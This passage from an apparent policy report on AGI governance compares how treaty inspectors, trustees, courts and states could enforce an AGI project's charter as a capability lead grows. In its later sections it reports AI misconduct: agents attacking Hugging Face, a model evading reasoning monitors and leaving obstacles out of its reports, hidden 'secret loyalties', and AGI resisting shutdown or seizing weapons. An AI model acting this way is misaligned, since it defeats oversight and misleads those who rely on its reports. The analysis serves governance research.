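An AGI treaty could copy much of this process. A host state could declare its large data centres, and inspectors could count the chips and check records of their use. It would be harder for them to determine what a model could do, because no test measures that as reliably as a scale weighs uranium.

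### An inspection power nobody has used

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, goes further on paper. Any party can demand an inspection of any site in another party's territory, and the convention gives the other party no right to refuse. The demand goes to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which must carry out the inspection unless three-quarters of its 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it.

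| | Nuclear safeguards | Chemical challenge inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts an inspection | The IAEA | Any party |
| Where inspectors can go | Declared sites, and more places under the Additional Protocol | Any site the complaining party names |
| Notice | Often 24 hours under the Additional Protocol | 12 hours before inspectors reach the country |
| Who responds to a refusal | The Board of Governors, then the Security Council | The OPCW's member states, then the UN |
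| Use | Routine, but special inspections are very rare | None |

A state that refused a challenge inspection would be breaking the treaty, whether or not it was hiding anything. But no state has ever requested one. A government that accused another and found nothing would be embarrassed and might face an inspection in return. It might also have to reveal how its spies had found the site. The OPCW does carry out routine inspections, and by 2023 its inspectors had verified the destruction of every stockpile that states had declared.

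Even a willing host has time to prepare. Including the 12 hours' notice, it has up to five days, because it can keep inspectors outside a site for 108 hours after they reach the country. It may also cover sensitive equipment and log off computers to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. Chemical traces may survive all this, but an AI laboratory could delete its logs or copy a model elsewhere within hours. Inspectors who couldn't use its computers would also learn very little.

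The United States has also weakened the duty to admit inspectors. A 1998 law lets the president refuse a challenge inspection that may threaten national security. A president would probably want the same power over visits to an AGI laboratory.

### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and first allowed inspections in 1992. The inspectors' samples suggested that it had produced plutonium more often than it admitted. In February 1993, the IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced it was leaving the treaty. The agency reported North Korea to the Security Council, which only urged the country to cooperate.

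Other governments could still offer North Korea incentives. It suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, a day before it would have taken effect, and in 1994 agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium plants. In return, it would get fuel oil and two reactors less suited to making weapons material. Inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years.

In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and oil deliveries stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced its withdrawal again on 10 January 2003. Parties must normally give three months' notice, but North Korea claimed that it needed to give only one more day because it had already given the rest in 1993. The IAEA reported North Korea to the Security Council in February. China opposed sanctions, and the council imposed none for more than three years.

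North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006. Five days later the Security Council imposed sanctions over the nuclear programme. The Council has tightened them several times, and by 2017 had banned most of North Korea's exports. Despite the sanctions, North Korea tested five more weapons after the first and has kept its arsenal.

The guardians noticed this breach 13 years before the test, so better information would not have been enough. They had the most influence while North Korea still wanted something in exchange for its plutonium. After the test, sanctions made the country poorer but did not make it disarm. North Korea could already threaten Seoul with artillery in the 1990s, and China has never wanted the North Korean government to collapse, so nuclear weapons are not the only reason the sanctions failed.

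### Iran

Inspectors learned in 2003 that Iran had hidden nuclear work from them for 18 years. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, and the council imposed its first sanctions that December. Iran kept building centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Tougher sanctions followed, including American and European measures that cut Iran's oil exports by about half.

Under a 2015 agreement with six powers, Iran accepted strict limits and much closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions. It gave up about 98% of its enriched uranium. The agreement also prevented a Security Council veto from protecting Iran. If one of the other parties reported a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them lifted, and a permanent member that wanted sanctions could veto that vote.

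The Iran nuclear agreement failed because one of its guardians, the United States, withdrew in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly found Iran within the agreement's limits. Iran started exceeding those limits a year later and by 2021 was enriching uranium to 60%, close to the level needed for a weapon.

The IAEA's board found Iran in breach on 12 June 2025. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States later bombed three nuclear sites. Iran suspended its cooperation with inspectors. In September, Britain, France and Germany used the 2015 mechanism to bring back UN sanctions, though Russia and China called this unlawful. Inspectors returned to some undamaged sites, but not to the enrichment plants that had been attacked.

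American and Israeli forces struck Iran's nuclear sites again in a war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. In September 2026 the board again reported Iran to the Security Council. As of November, inspectors had worked only at the Bushehr power station since February, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*.

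Nobody outside Iran can verify what happened to its uranium. The IAEA's last estimate was 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, but EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) notes that the estimate dates from 13 June 2025, the day Israel first attacked. By the agency's rule of thumb, that amount would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

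Iran blames the attacks for the lack of routine inspections. It told the agency that expecting them during continuous aggression was "irrational", according to *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026), from the state broadcaster PressTV. Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, said inspectors would get no access until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met. He also suggested that the inspectors wanted to see damaged plants to assess American weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي*. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, wants technical steps towards inspections now, without waiting for a political settlement.

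Iran's suspicion is self-serving, but the problem is real, because an inspector's report of where a state keeps its uranium is useful to anyone planning to bomb it. A state that expects an attack will therefore want to hide more. The attacks destroyed much of Iran's equipment and slowed it down, and Grossi said in October that he saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair the damaged plants. But the attackers, like everyone else outside Iran, lost track of its most dangerous material.

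### How far the nuclear cases apply to AI

Both cases suggest that guardians should act before a project gets the capability it wants. Opponents have repeatedly bombed Iran, which has no known nuclear weapon, but nobody has bombed North Korea since it tested one. Two countries are a small sample, and their neighbours and allies differ, but leaders of other states may well draw the same lesson.

North Korea carried out its first nuclear test three years and nine months after announcing its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An AGI project might need far less time to gain a decisive lead after refusing an inspection. Seismometers around the world detected North Korea's test, but a model could pass an important threshold inside a data centre without any outsider noticing.

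Sanctions would probably have less effect on an AGI project that had already succeeded. A nuclear weapon protected North Korea's leaders but did nothing for its economy, whereas AGI could provide labour, inventions and better ways to evade sanctions. The enforcers would also be in a weaker position, because an AGI treaty would have to restrain the United States or China, while North Korea and Iran were much weaker than the states that confronted them.

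AGI projects are in some ways easier for guardians to monitor than nuclear weapons programmes, because the most advanced projects need huge numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, which are harder to hide than a few hundred kilograms of uranium. But a finished model is easy to copy, so inspectors would have to catch a forbidden training run before it ended.

### Building AGI together

A treaty could let other states do more than inspect a national project by making them part-owners, with votes on what the project does. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought draw on the example of Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States founded Intelsat with ten other countries in 1964. An American company, Comsat, managed the system and started with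 61% of the votes.

Under the first agreement, major decisions needed Comsat's votes plus at least 12.5 percentage points from other members. The others held 39% between them, so Comsat needed the support of about a third of them:

12.5 ÷ 39 ≈ 32%.

The United States could block a major decision but not make one alone. In 1973, a permanent treaty capped any member's share of the board's votes at 40% and sent legal disputes to binding arbitration.

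For AGI, a similar rule could require partners' consent to a large training run or a release. Such a decision could not lawfully go ahead without the partners' votes, so they would not need to win a lawsuit to stop it. MacAskill and Hadshar consider the model realistic because the leading country keeps most of its control and its partners still get a share of the benefits. The countries could also begin with temporary terms and settle the rest later.

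The weakness of a treaty is that the host country would still have physical control of the project. If the data centres were in the United States, an American government could ignore a vote and keep the project running with its own staff. Arbitrators could award compensation, but they couldn't send anyone to switch off the machines. The partners could protect themselves by placing an essential part of the project in their own countries. An American-led group would also leave out China, which might speed up its own programme in response.

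CERN's treaty provides another kind of penalty by letting member states expel one that fails to meet its essential obligations. Expulsion might worry a member that needs the laboratory's results, but it would be an odd way to restrain the host country.

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch proposed, on behalf of the United States, that a UN authority own or manage the world's dangerous nuclear activities and that no state be able to veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its few bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. A country ahead in AGI would face a similar dispute over whether it or its rivals should accept controls first.

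### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

The most detailed recent draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would stop the race. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, published it in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs and research that could make the limits easier to evade.

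Their draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4, which was released in 2023. The limit would be a twentieth of that, and far below what today's leading models take to train. Anyone who owns AI chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, a powerful chip from 2022, would have to keep them in monitored facilities.

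The inspectors' evidence would include chip sales, visits to data centres, governments' own intelligence and reports from whistleblowers. If a state refused to comply, the others could start with sanctions and, as a last resort, disable or destroy its AI facilities. This would make states much stronger guardians than they are under the NPT, which does not authorise anyone to attack a violator.

MIRI's researchers believe the agreement was technically workable when they wrote it, but they accept that better algorithms could undermine it and that governments lack the political will to adopt it. The last resort is also hard to believe when the violator has nuclear weapons. The agreement would also leave no frontier AGI project whose charter needed a guardian, except perhaps one the parties later agreed to allow.

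Existing treaty law is much milder. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in 2024, requires states to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. But it doesn't cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, so a secret national AGI programme could fall entirely outside it. Parties must settle their disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means they choose, so one party cannot take another to court under the convention without the other's agreement.

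### Deterrence by sabotage

States might restrain one another without any treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a major power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival gain decisive control. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, each state holds back because it expects the others to sabotage any bid for dominance.

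The sabotage could start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run. If these failed, a state could attack power stations or bomb data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors think MAIM already describes the position of the leading powers, and they want governments to make it more stable. Their suggestions include building data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and agreeing on what would provoke one.

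A simplified calculation shows when the threat is believable. Write *p* for the chance that a rival project is about to achieve dominance, *s* for the chance that sabotage would stop it, *L* for what the threatened state would lose if it did nothing and the project succeeded, and *C* for the cost of attacking, including retaliation. The threatened state gains by attacking when

*p* × *s* × *L* > *C*.

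Suppose *L* is 100 and *C* is 20. If sabotage has a 50% chance of working, the state should attack once it puts the chance of a rival's success above 40%. If the rival hides or protects its data centres and the chance of successful sabotage falls to 25%, the state should wait until it is 80% sure the rival will succeed. If the chance of successful sabotage is below 20%, the state should never attack. These numbers are invented, but they show why a state has less reason to attack a project that can protect itself.

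Critics doubt that states could judge *p* well enough. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that a rival might miss a real breakthrough or attack over a false alarm. A project about to reach superintelligence may look much like one training another commercial model, whereas a nuclear launch is hard to mistake for anything else. In 2025, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND also raised doubts about whether attacks would succeed and asked whether threatening them would make war more likely.

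The analogy with nuclear deterrence is also weaker than it looks. Under mutual assured destruction, a state strikes only in retaliation, so both sides are safe while neither attacks. MAIM requires a state to strike before its rival has attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence doesn't need perfect information or exact red lines. That is a fair point about deterrence in general, but a mistaken attack on a nuclear power would do great harm.

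The attacks on Iran show some of the limits of sabotage. They destroyed important facilities, but the attackers struck again within nine months, and inspectors still can't locate the uranium. A sabotaged AI company could rebuild from a copy of its model if it had enough chips left.

A saboteur also makes a poor guardian of a charter. It wants to prevent a rival's dominance and has little reason to care whether the project shares its benefits or tests its models properly. It might attack a project that had kept every promise. The threat of sabotage could be more useful within a treaty if the parties had agreed beforehand what counted as a breach and which milder penalties to try first.

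### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two governments whose agreement matters most, have started to talk about AI. They held their first dialogue during trade negotiations in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month they announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The White House promised another exchange "by November 2026", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

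An incident channel could give each government information it would otherwise have to get by spying. But in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, who advises companies on China and technology, said that both countries would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents at home, then agree which incidents were serious enough to pass on. He suggested that one trigger might be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Even then, the channel would not have helped in the week before OpenAI realised that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

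Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had bigger hopes for the next meeting, where he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", but he did not say what these would be or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

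Bessent described one specific commitment, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview he put it more narrowly, saying that AI should not act alone in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The narrower version might allow an AI system to choose a minor target by itself.

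The commitment did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The announced terms include no inspections, court, penalties or limits on building AGI. Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, when they also had tariffs to discuss.

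## What each guardian can still see and do after a capability gap opens

A guardian deters a breach only while the penalty a project expects exceeds its gain, and a capability gap can change both. Write *q* for the chance that the guardian notices and proves the breach in time, *L* for the loss it can then impose, and *G* for the gain. Deterrence then requires

*q* × *L* > *G*.

Vanberg's condition for a government deciding whether to obey a court has the same form.

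Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project would gain 100 by skipping a safety test that its charter requires. If a guardian has a 0.4 chance of imposing a loss of 400, the expected loss is 160, and the project is better off running the test. Now suppose a capability gap has opened, and the guardian has only a 0.1 chance of proving the breach in time. It can impose a loss of only 200, because the project depends less on outsiders. The expected loss falls to 20, while the gain rises to 1,000 because skipping the test might now secure a commanding lead.

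Any one of these changes would have ended deterrence. The lower chance alone would cut the expected loss to 40, and the smaller penalty alone would cut it to 80, both less than the original gain of 100. The larger gain of 1,000 alone would exceed the original expected loss of 160. Better detection could not restore deterrence after the gap opens, because even certain proof of a breach would bring a loss of only 200. Inspectors and auditors therefore deter a project only while the guardian also has a penalty that the project fears.

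The condition assumes that leaders weigh gains against losses. Some would keep the charter simply because they had promised to. Others might believe the world will be safe only if they win the race, and few penalties would deter them.

### Three stages of a lead

A project with a lead of months has the best models, but its rivals catch up within a year. The project releases most of its best models soon after training them, so outsiders can test them.

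In the internal research stage, the project's own systems do most of its research and its best models stay inside the organisation, so outsiders can no longer measure its lead. Customers might notice no change, because the project may keep selling weaker models.

With a decisive strategic advantage, the project could prevail over all opposition, states included.

A project could stall before reaching the last stage. Several rivals could also automate their research at about the same time, in which case perhaps none would gain a large lead.

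### How large the leads were in late 2026

As far as outsiders could tell, the leading projects were still months ahead in late 2026. In May, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's capabilities index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag in cyber capabilities was six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

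These figures support people who doubt that a large gap will ever open. They also mean a guardian without its own laboratory can study systems roughly as capable as the leader's were a few months earlier.

The true lag may be longer, because comparisons of public models leave out whatever the leading companies have not released. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it also warns that some companies run open models badly for their customers, which could make the gap look too large.

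Another reason for doubt is that automated research may not speed itself up enough. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the feedback from AI improving AI would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In a simplified version of the argument, each gain in capability produces a further gain *r* times as large. If *r* is below 1, the gains add up to 1 ÷ (1 − *r*) times the original. If the feedback is five to ten times too weak, *r* is between 0.1 and 0.2, and the further gains add only 11% to 25% to the original. Naam still expects very rapid progress, but no sudden explosion.

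The best evidence since he published his estimate in September is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, with access to internal data and about 15 interviews. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and said the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

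Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's main measurement, based on test scores, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate. Other ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR's staff guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

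The test scores might exaggerate real progress, because they cover tasks that are easy to check. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the earlier period may also have been unusually slow. Employees guessed in informal polls that the newest model made them up to 12 times faster, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times.

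None of this refutes Naam, since research can double in speed without runaway acceleration. Anthropic also had not clearly reached the internal research stage, since its researchers told METR that AI mostly assisted them and seldom worked alone. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. But in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Benjamin Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude could be leading the company's research by mid-2027.

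### Why a short lead could matter more

A four-month lead becomes more valuable if AI speeds up research. Suppose a project is four months ahead, and its pace rises to *s* times that of its rivals. After *t* months its lead, measured in months of the rivals' progress, is

4 + (*s* − 1) × *t*.

If a project starts four months ahead of its rivals and works twice as fast, it is 16 months ahead after a year. At 1.3 times their pace the lead is 7.6 months, and at three times it is 28. Musk's federal lawsuit took 21 months from filing to verdict. If a guardian's suit took as long, a project working at twice its rivals' pace would be 25 months ahead by the verdict.

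METR compared Anthropic with its own past, so its figures do not measure how much faster Anthropic is than its rivals, which are also using AI for research. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first released model to meet its own "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. If every company doubles its pace, a rival will still catch up in four months, but the leader's lead will be worth eight months of progress at the old pace.

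### What outsiders stop seeing

Customers, academics and competitors can test a model once a company releases it, but not while the company uses it only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that most legal duties start only when a company releases a system, and that disclosure rules for internal use are minimal. California's frontier AI law is a partial exception because it requires large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

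Internal systems are also harder to inspect. They may write one another's code and start training runs that change later models, so an inspector who checks one model's answers could miss a danger that comes from several systems working together. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that research will be automated almost entirely out of public view.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much a guardian's view can depend on which documents it gets. The public version said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic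 rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

The difference mattered because Anthropic has a threshold meant to give early warning of automated research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that July's models posed little catastrophic risk but thought the models might already have crossed that threshold. A shareholder would have had only the public version, while Anthropic's trustees could have asked for the private one.

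Even METR could not publish most of the evidence it had found most informative, because Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information and removed it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that explaining exactly what drove the speed-up would be commercially harmful and might help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This concern is reasonable and becomes more serious as the lead grows, but it would give both careful and dishonest projects grounds to tell the public less.

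Guardians with private access would be able to see a project's capabilities for longer than those without it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an earlier assessment in which METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An assessor who works with several companies can notice that one of them is pulling ahead. But METR depends on the companies' consent, and a project with something to hide could refuse.

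Access to a model may also become less useful. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. In some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, and it more often left known obstacles out of reports on its work. An inspector who questioned such a system, or read its account of an experiment, could be falsely reassured.

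### Ownership and money

Trustees, a nonprofit and shareholders all rely on legal title. Their votes count because banks, employees and judges accept the results. A dismissed chief executive of a company months ahead of its rivals could not easily pay staff or sign contracts, so legal title is a strong source of power while the company needs other people to run it. That power would weaken once the project's own systems did that work and a dismissed leader still controlled them.

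Investors can also withhold money. A project that keeps its best models internal gets no sales revenue from them, so at first it may need investors more. But investors who expect the project to win will compete to fund it, so one refusal would have little effect. If its systems become good enough to run profitable businesses, the project could eventually fund its own growth.

A leading company might even use the law to extend its lead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that companies at the frontier could turn a temporary advantage into permanent dominance, for instance by filing broad patents on an unprecedented scale. Courts would then protect the project's patents against its rivals.

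### Staff who can refuse

In 2023 OpenAI's staff defeated its board by threatening to leave. Staff could also use that threat to support a guardian, by refusing to work on a system that the charter forbids. This will probably be one of the first sources of a guardian's power to weaken, because the projects are trying to automate the research that their staff do.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, and that AI that could do all these jobs would remove that need. It describes the danger of "singular loyalty", in which the systems that replace people obey one leader. Strikes would no longer stop the work, and there would be no employees to warn a guardian.

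The numbers involved could be enormous. Davidson and colleagues work from a projection that in 2030 the largest AI company will have computing power of about 10²³ operations per second. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI were as efficient as the brain, the company could therefore run between

10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 1 million and 10²³ ÷ 10¹³ = 10 billion

copies of a human-level system. Even the low figure is far more than the few thousand people a leading laboratory employs.

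Staff would not lose their influence all at once. While AI mainly assists researchers, a walkout would still hurt the project. For a time, the few people who understood all of it might even become harder to replace.

Automation could also help a guardian. If OpenAI's board had been able to run the company with AI systems in 2023, it could have let the staff leave. This would have worked only if the systems obeyed the board rather than the chief executive it had dismissed.

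### Chips, electricity and force

A guardian with influence over suppliers could cut a project off from new chips. Parts of the supply chain depend on very few companies. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so foreign governments can have some leverage over an American project. But a cut-off takes effect slowly. The Netherlands has blocked sales of ASML's most advanced machines to China since 2019, and by 2023 the Chinese company SMIC was making fairly advanced chips with older equipment.

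A project also keeps the chips it already has, and its own systems may find ways to use them better. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. Withholding chips would slow a project, but it might not remove the cause of its lead. Suppliers that own part of a project, as Amazon and Google own part of Anthropic, may also be reluctant to withhold chips from it.

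Cutting off electricity would work much faster. A state could order a utility to disconnect a data centre, though some have their own gas turbines. It could also send police to switch off the machines. Every data centre is on some state's territory, and a company with better software still has no army, which is a good reason to expect the host state to remain stronger than a company in the internal research stage.

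The host state would still have to know about the breach and want to stop it. If the project were a national programme, the government would be sending police against itself. A company could also copy its model to another country before the police arrived.

A state's use of force may come to depend on AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how soldiers and police restrain a government by refusing some orders, a check that would weaken if machines replaced them. Davidson and colleagues write that a project with superhuman hacking skills might seize control of a state's autonomous weapons. It might not need many, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out. This danger is remote while people operate most weapons, but it grows as armies automate.

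### Public support and rival systems

Voters can remove a government that tolerates a breach, and customers can leave the company responsible. In October 2025, Transformer's *A deal not worth making* argued that supporters of AI safety were in a strong position because voters were worried about AI and wanted it regulated. Public support may outlast staff influence, since people can vote even if nobody needs their labour. But public support takes time to organise, and people can only protest against a breach they have heard about.

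*Gradual Disempowerment* says that a state with advanced enough AI could predict unrest and suppress it before it had any effect. A project could also win people over. If its systems had produced cheap cures for common diseases, many voters would oppose a guardian who wanted to switch those systems off.

A guardian with a rival AI system comparable to the project's could check the project's technical claims and defend its own computers, and the project's customers could switch to a rival. Rivals now narrow the gap partly by distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one. They cannot do this with a model that stays internal, so their systems may fall behind early in the internal research stage, about when guardians most need them.

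### Seven guardians compared

The ratings below are rough judgements. They assume that each guardian wants to enforce the charter and that the project has the legal form that gives the guardian its powers. The rating for states also assumes a treaty with inspections, and no such treaty exists yet for AGI.

| Guardian | Lead of months: information | Lead of months: leverage | Internal research: information | Internal research: leverage | Decisive advantage: information | Decisive advantage: leverage |
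|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustees | Moderate | Moderate | Weak | Moderate | Weak | None |
| Controlling nonprofit | Strong | Strong | Moderate | Moderate | Weak | None |
| Shareholders | Weak | Moderate | Weak | Weak | None | None |
| Donors | Weak | Weak | None | Weak | None | None |
| Attorneys general | Moderate | Moderate | Weak | Moderate | None | None |
| Constitutional courts | Weak | Moderate | Weak | Weak | None | None |
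| States that are parties to a treaty | Moderate | Moderate | Weak | Moderate | Weak | None |

A controlling nonprofit like OpenAI's starts in the best position, with power over the board and releases. Halting releases would achieve less once the company kept its best models internal, but the nonprofit could still dismiss directors and ask to examine those models.

Trustees like Anthropic's can see and do less from the start, because they must know what information to ask for and others can overrule them. In the internal research stage, fewer people could answer their questions, and AI systems might write many of the reports. The trustees would keep their power over the board even as they lost access to information.

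Shareholders see mainly board papers and can win little in court. They have moderate leverage at the start because investors can refuse to fund the next round, but that leverage weakens when others are eager to take their place. Donors can rarely sue. A trial might give them useful documents while the breach is fairly ordinary, but they have no way to learn about internal research, and a rich project could easily repay a gift.

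Attorneys general can subpoena documents, though California obtained little from OpenAI that way. They would struggle to ask the right questions about models that nobody outside the company had used. They would lose less of their power to act, because a judge could still impose penalties or order changes, and the state could enforce the order against a company on its territory.

From the start, secrecy limits what a constitutional court can learn. The court also needs support from another branch of government, which would be less likely in the internal research stage, when politicians might believe their country was about to win the race.

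Treaty inspectors who counted chips and measured electricity use would learn a lot about a project with a lead of months, but much less about how much research its systems were doing. The other states could still withhold chips or impose sanctions, though the North Korean and Iranian cases give little reason to think this leverage is strong.

The last column follows from the definition of a decisive strategic advantage. If a project can prevail over all opposition, no guardian can make it obey. Trustees and nonprofit directors might still receive reports, but could not check them. Foreign governments might see new factories or weapons in satellite images. The other guardians would know only what the project chose to publish.

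Leaders with such an advantage could still choose to follow the charter, but whether they did would depend on their character. They might also have lost control of their own systems. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought that takes this possibility seriously and fears that an AGI would resist being turned off. In that case, a court order to the leaders would be useless even if they wanted to obey.

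### Failure and capture

A guardian fails if it tries to enforce the charter and cannot, as OpenAI's board did in 2023. It is captured if it has effective powers but uses them on behalf of the people it should restrain, or of a government with its own plans for the project.

The deterrence condition can include this risk. If *w* is the chance that the guardian is willing to act, the guardian deters a breach when *q* × *w* × *L* > *G*. In the invented example from before the gap, the expected loss was 160 against a gain of 100. If *w* is only one half, the expected loss falls to 80 and the project breaks the charter. Giving a failing guardian more staff or money may help, but a captured one could use them to defend the project.

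Shared directors and business ties, like those at OpenAI, may be enough for capture, even without bribes. Companies can also try to influence the officials who oversee them. Transformer reported that people expected Meta and the industry group Leading the Future to spend heavily on American elections to get favourable regulation. It doubted that this would work, because there was little evidence that a similar campaign by the cryptocurrency industry had swung elections.

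The tools a guardian relies on could also mislead it. Trustees without engineers might ask the project's own AI to explain the project's safety reports. Davidson and colleagues warn of "secret loyalties", in which a system appears to serve everyone while covertly advancing one person's interests. Researchers have built models that hide their aims until they can act on them, though only as demonstrations. A guardian far behind the project technically would struggle to detect such a loyalty. Even an AI with no secret loyalty might repeat its maker's mistakes.

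A captured guardian can be more harmful than no guardian. Its approval may persuade investors and officials that the project is safe, and the project can cite that approval in court. If a guardian loses a lawsuit or resigns in protest, others at least learn that something may be wrong.

Capture by the state is harder to recognise, because the guardian may still look active. Suppose a government presses a project's trustees to halt public releases for safety reasons, while its own officials keep access to the best models. The trustees would seem to be enforcing the charter while helping to concentrate the project's benefits in a few hands. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers use such exclusive access to gather power, and officials could do the same. The government could also use its police to make the project obey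 the trustees, which would solve the usual problem of disobedience, but nobody would be left to enforce the charter against the government.

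## How to write a guardian into a charter

A project's founders can give a guardian more power than the law gives it by default. Their charter should settle who the guardian is, what counts as a breach, what the guardian may inspect, what happens after a breach, who pays, and who appoints and removes the guardian.

### Naming the guardian

A guardian needs a legal route to a court or tribunal, and the route depends on the form of the charter.

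| Route | What gives the guardian standing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | It signs an agreement with the project and can sue over a broken promise | The project may argue that the contract takes too much authority from its directors |
| Purpose trust | The trust's founding document names it as an enforcer | It can sue the trustees, but not the company they oversee |
| Articles of a benefit corporation | In states that follow the Model Legislation, the articles can name it as a plaintiff | Delaware has no such rule |
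| Statute | The legislature gives it a right to sue | American courts still require a concrete injury |
| Treaty | The parties agree that each owes its duties to all the others | The host state must also accept a court |

A contract is the most flexible way to give a guardian power over a Delaware company. Since 2024 the state has expressly allowed a company to promise its current or prospective stockholders that it will not take certain actions without their approval. The rule does not mention people who own no stock, so the founders should give the guardian at least one share. They should also put the guardian's most important powers in the certificate of incorporation, because the contract cannot override the certificate.

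If Congress named the guardian in a statute, it could let the guardian sue on the government's behalf, so the guardian would not need to show an injury of its own. The False Claims Act already lets a private person sue a company that has defrauded the government and keep part of the money recovered. The Supreme Court held in 2000 that such a person has standing because the government has in effect assigned them part of its claim. This approach would work against a company with federal contracts, but hardly against a programme that the government runs itself.

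### Breaches an outsider can check

A promise to develop AI responsibly gives a guardian little to enforce, because the project can defend almost any decision as responsible. A guardian can more easily enforce rules about events that leave a dated record.

| Vague promise | Rule an outsider can check | Evidence |
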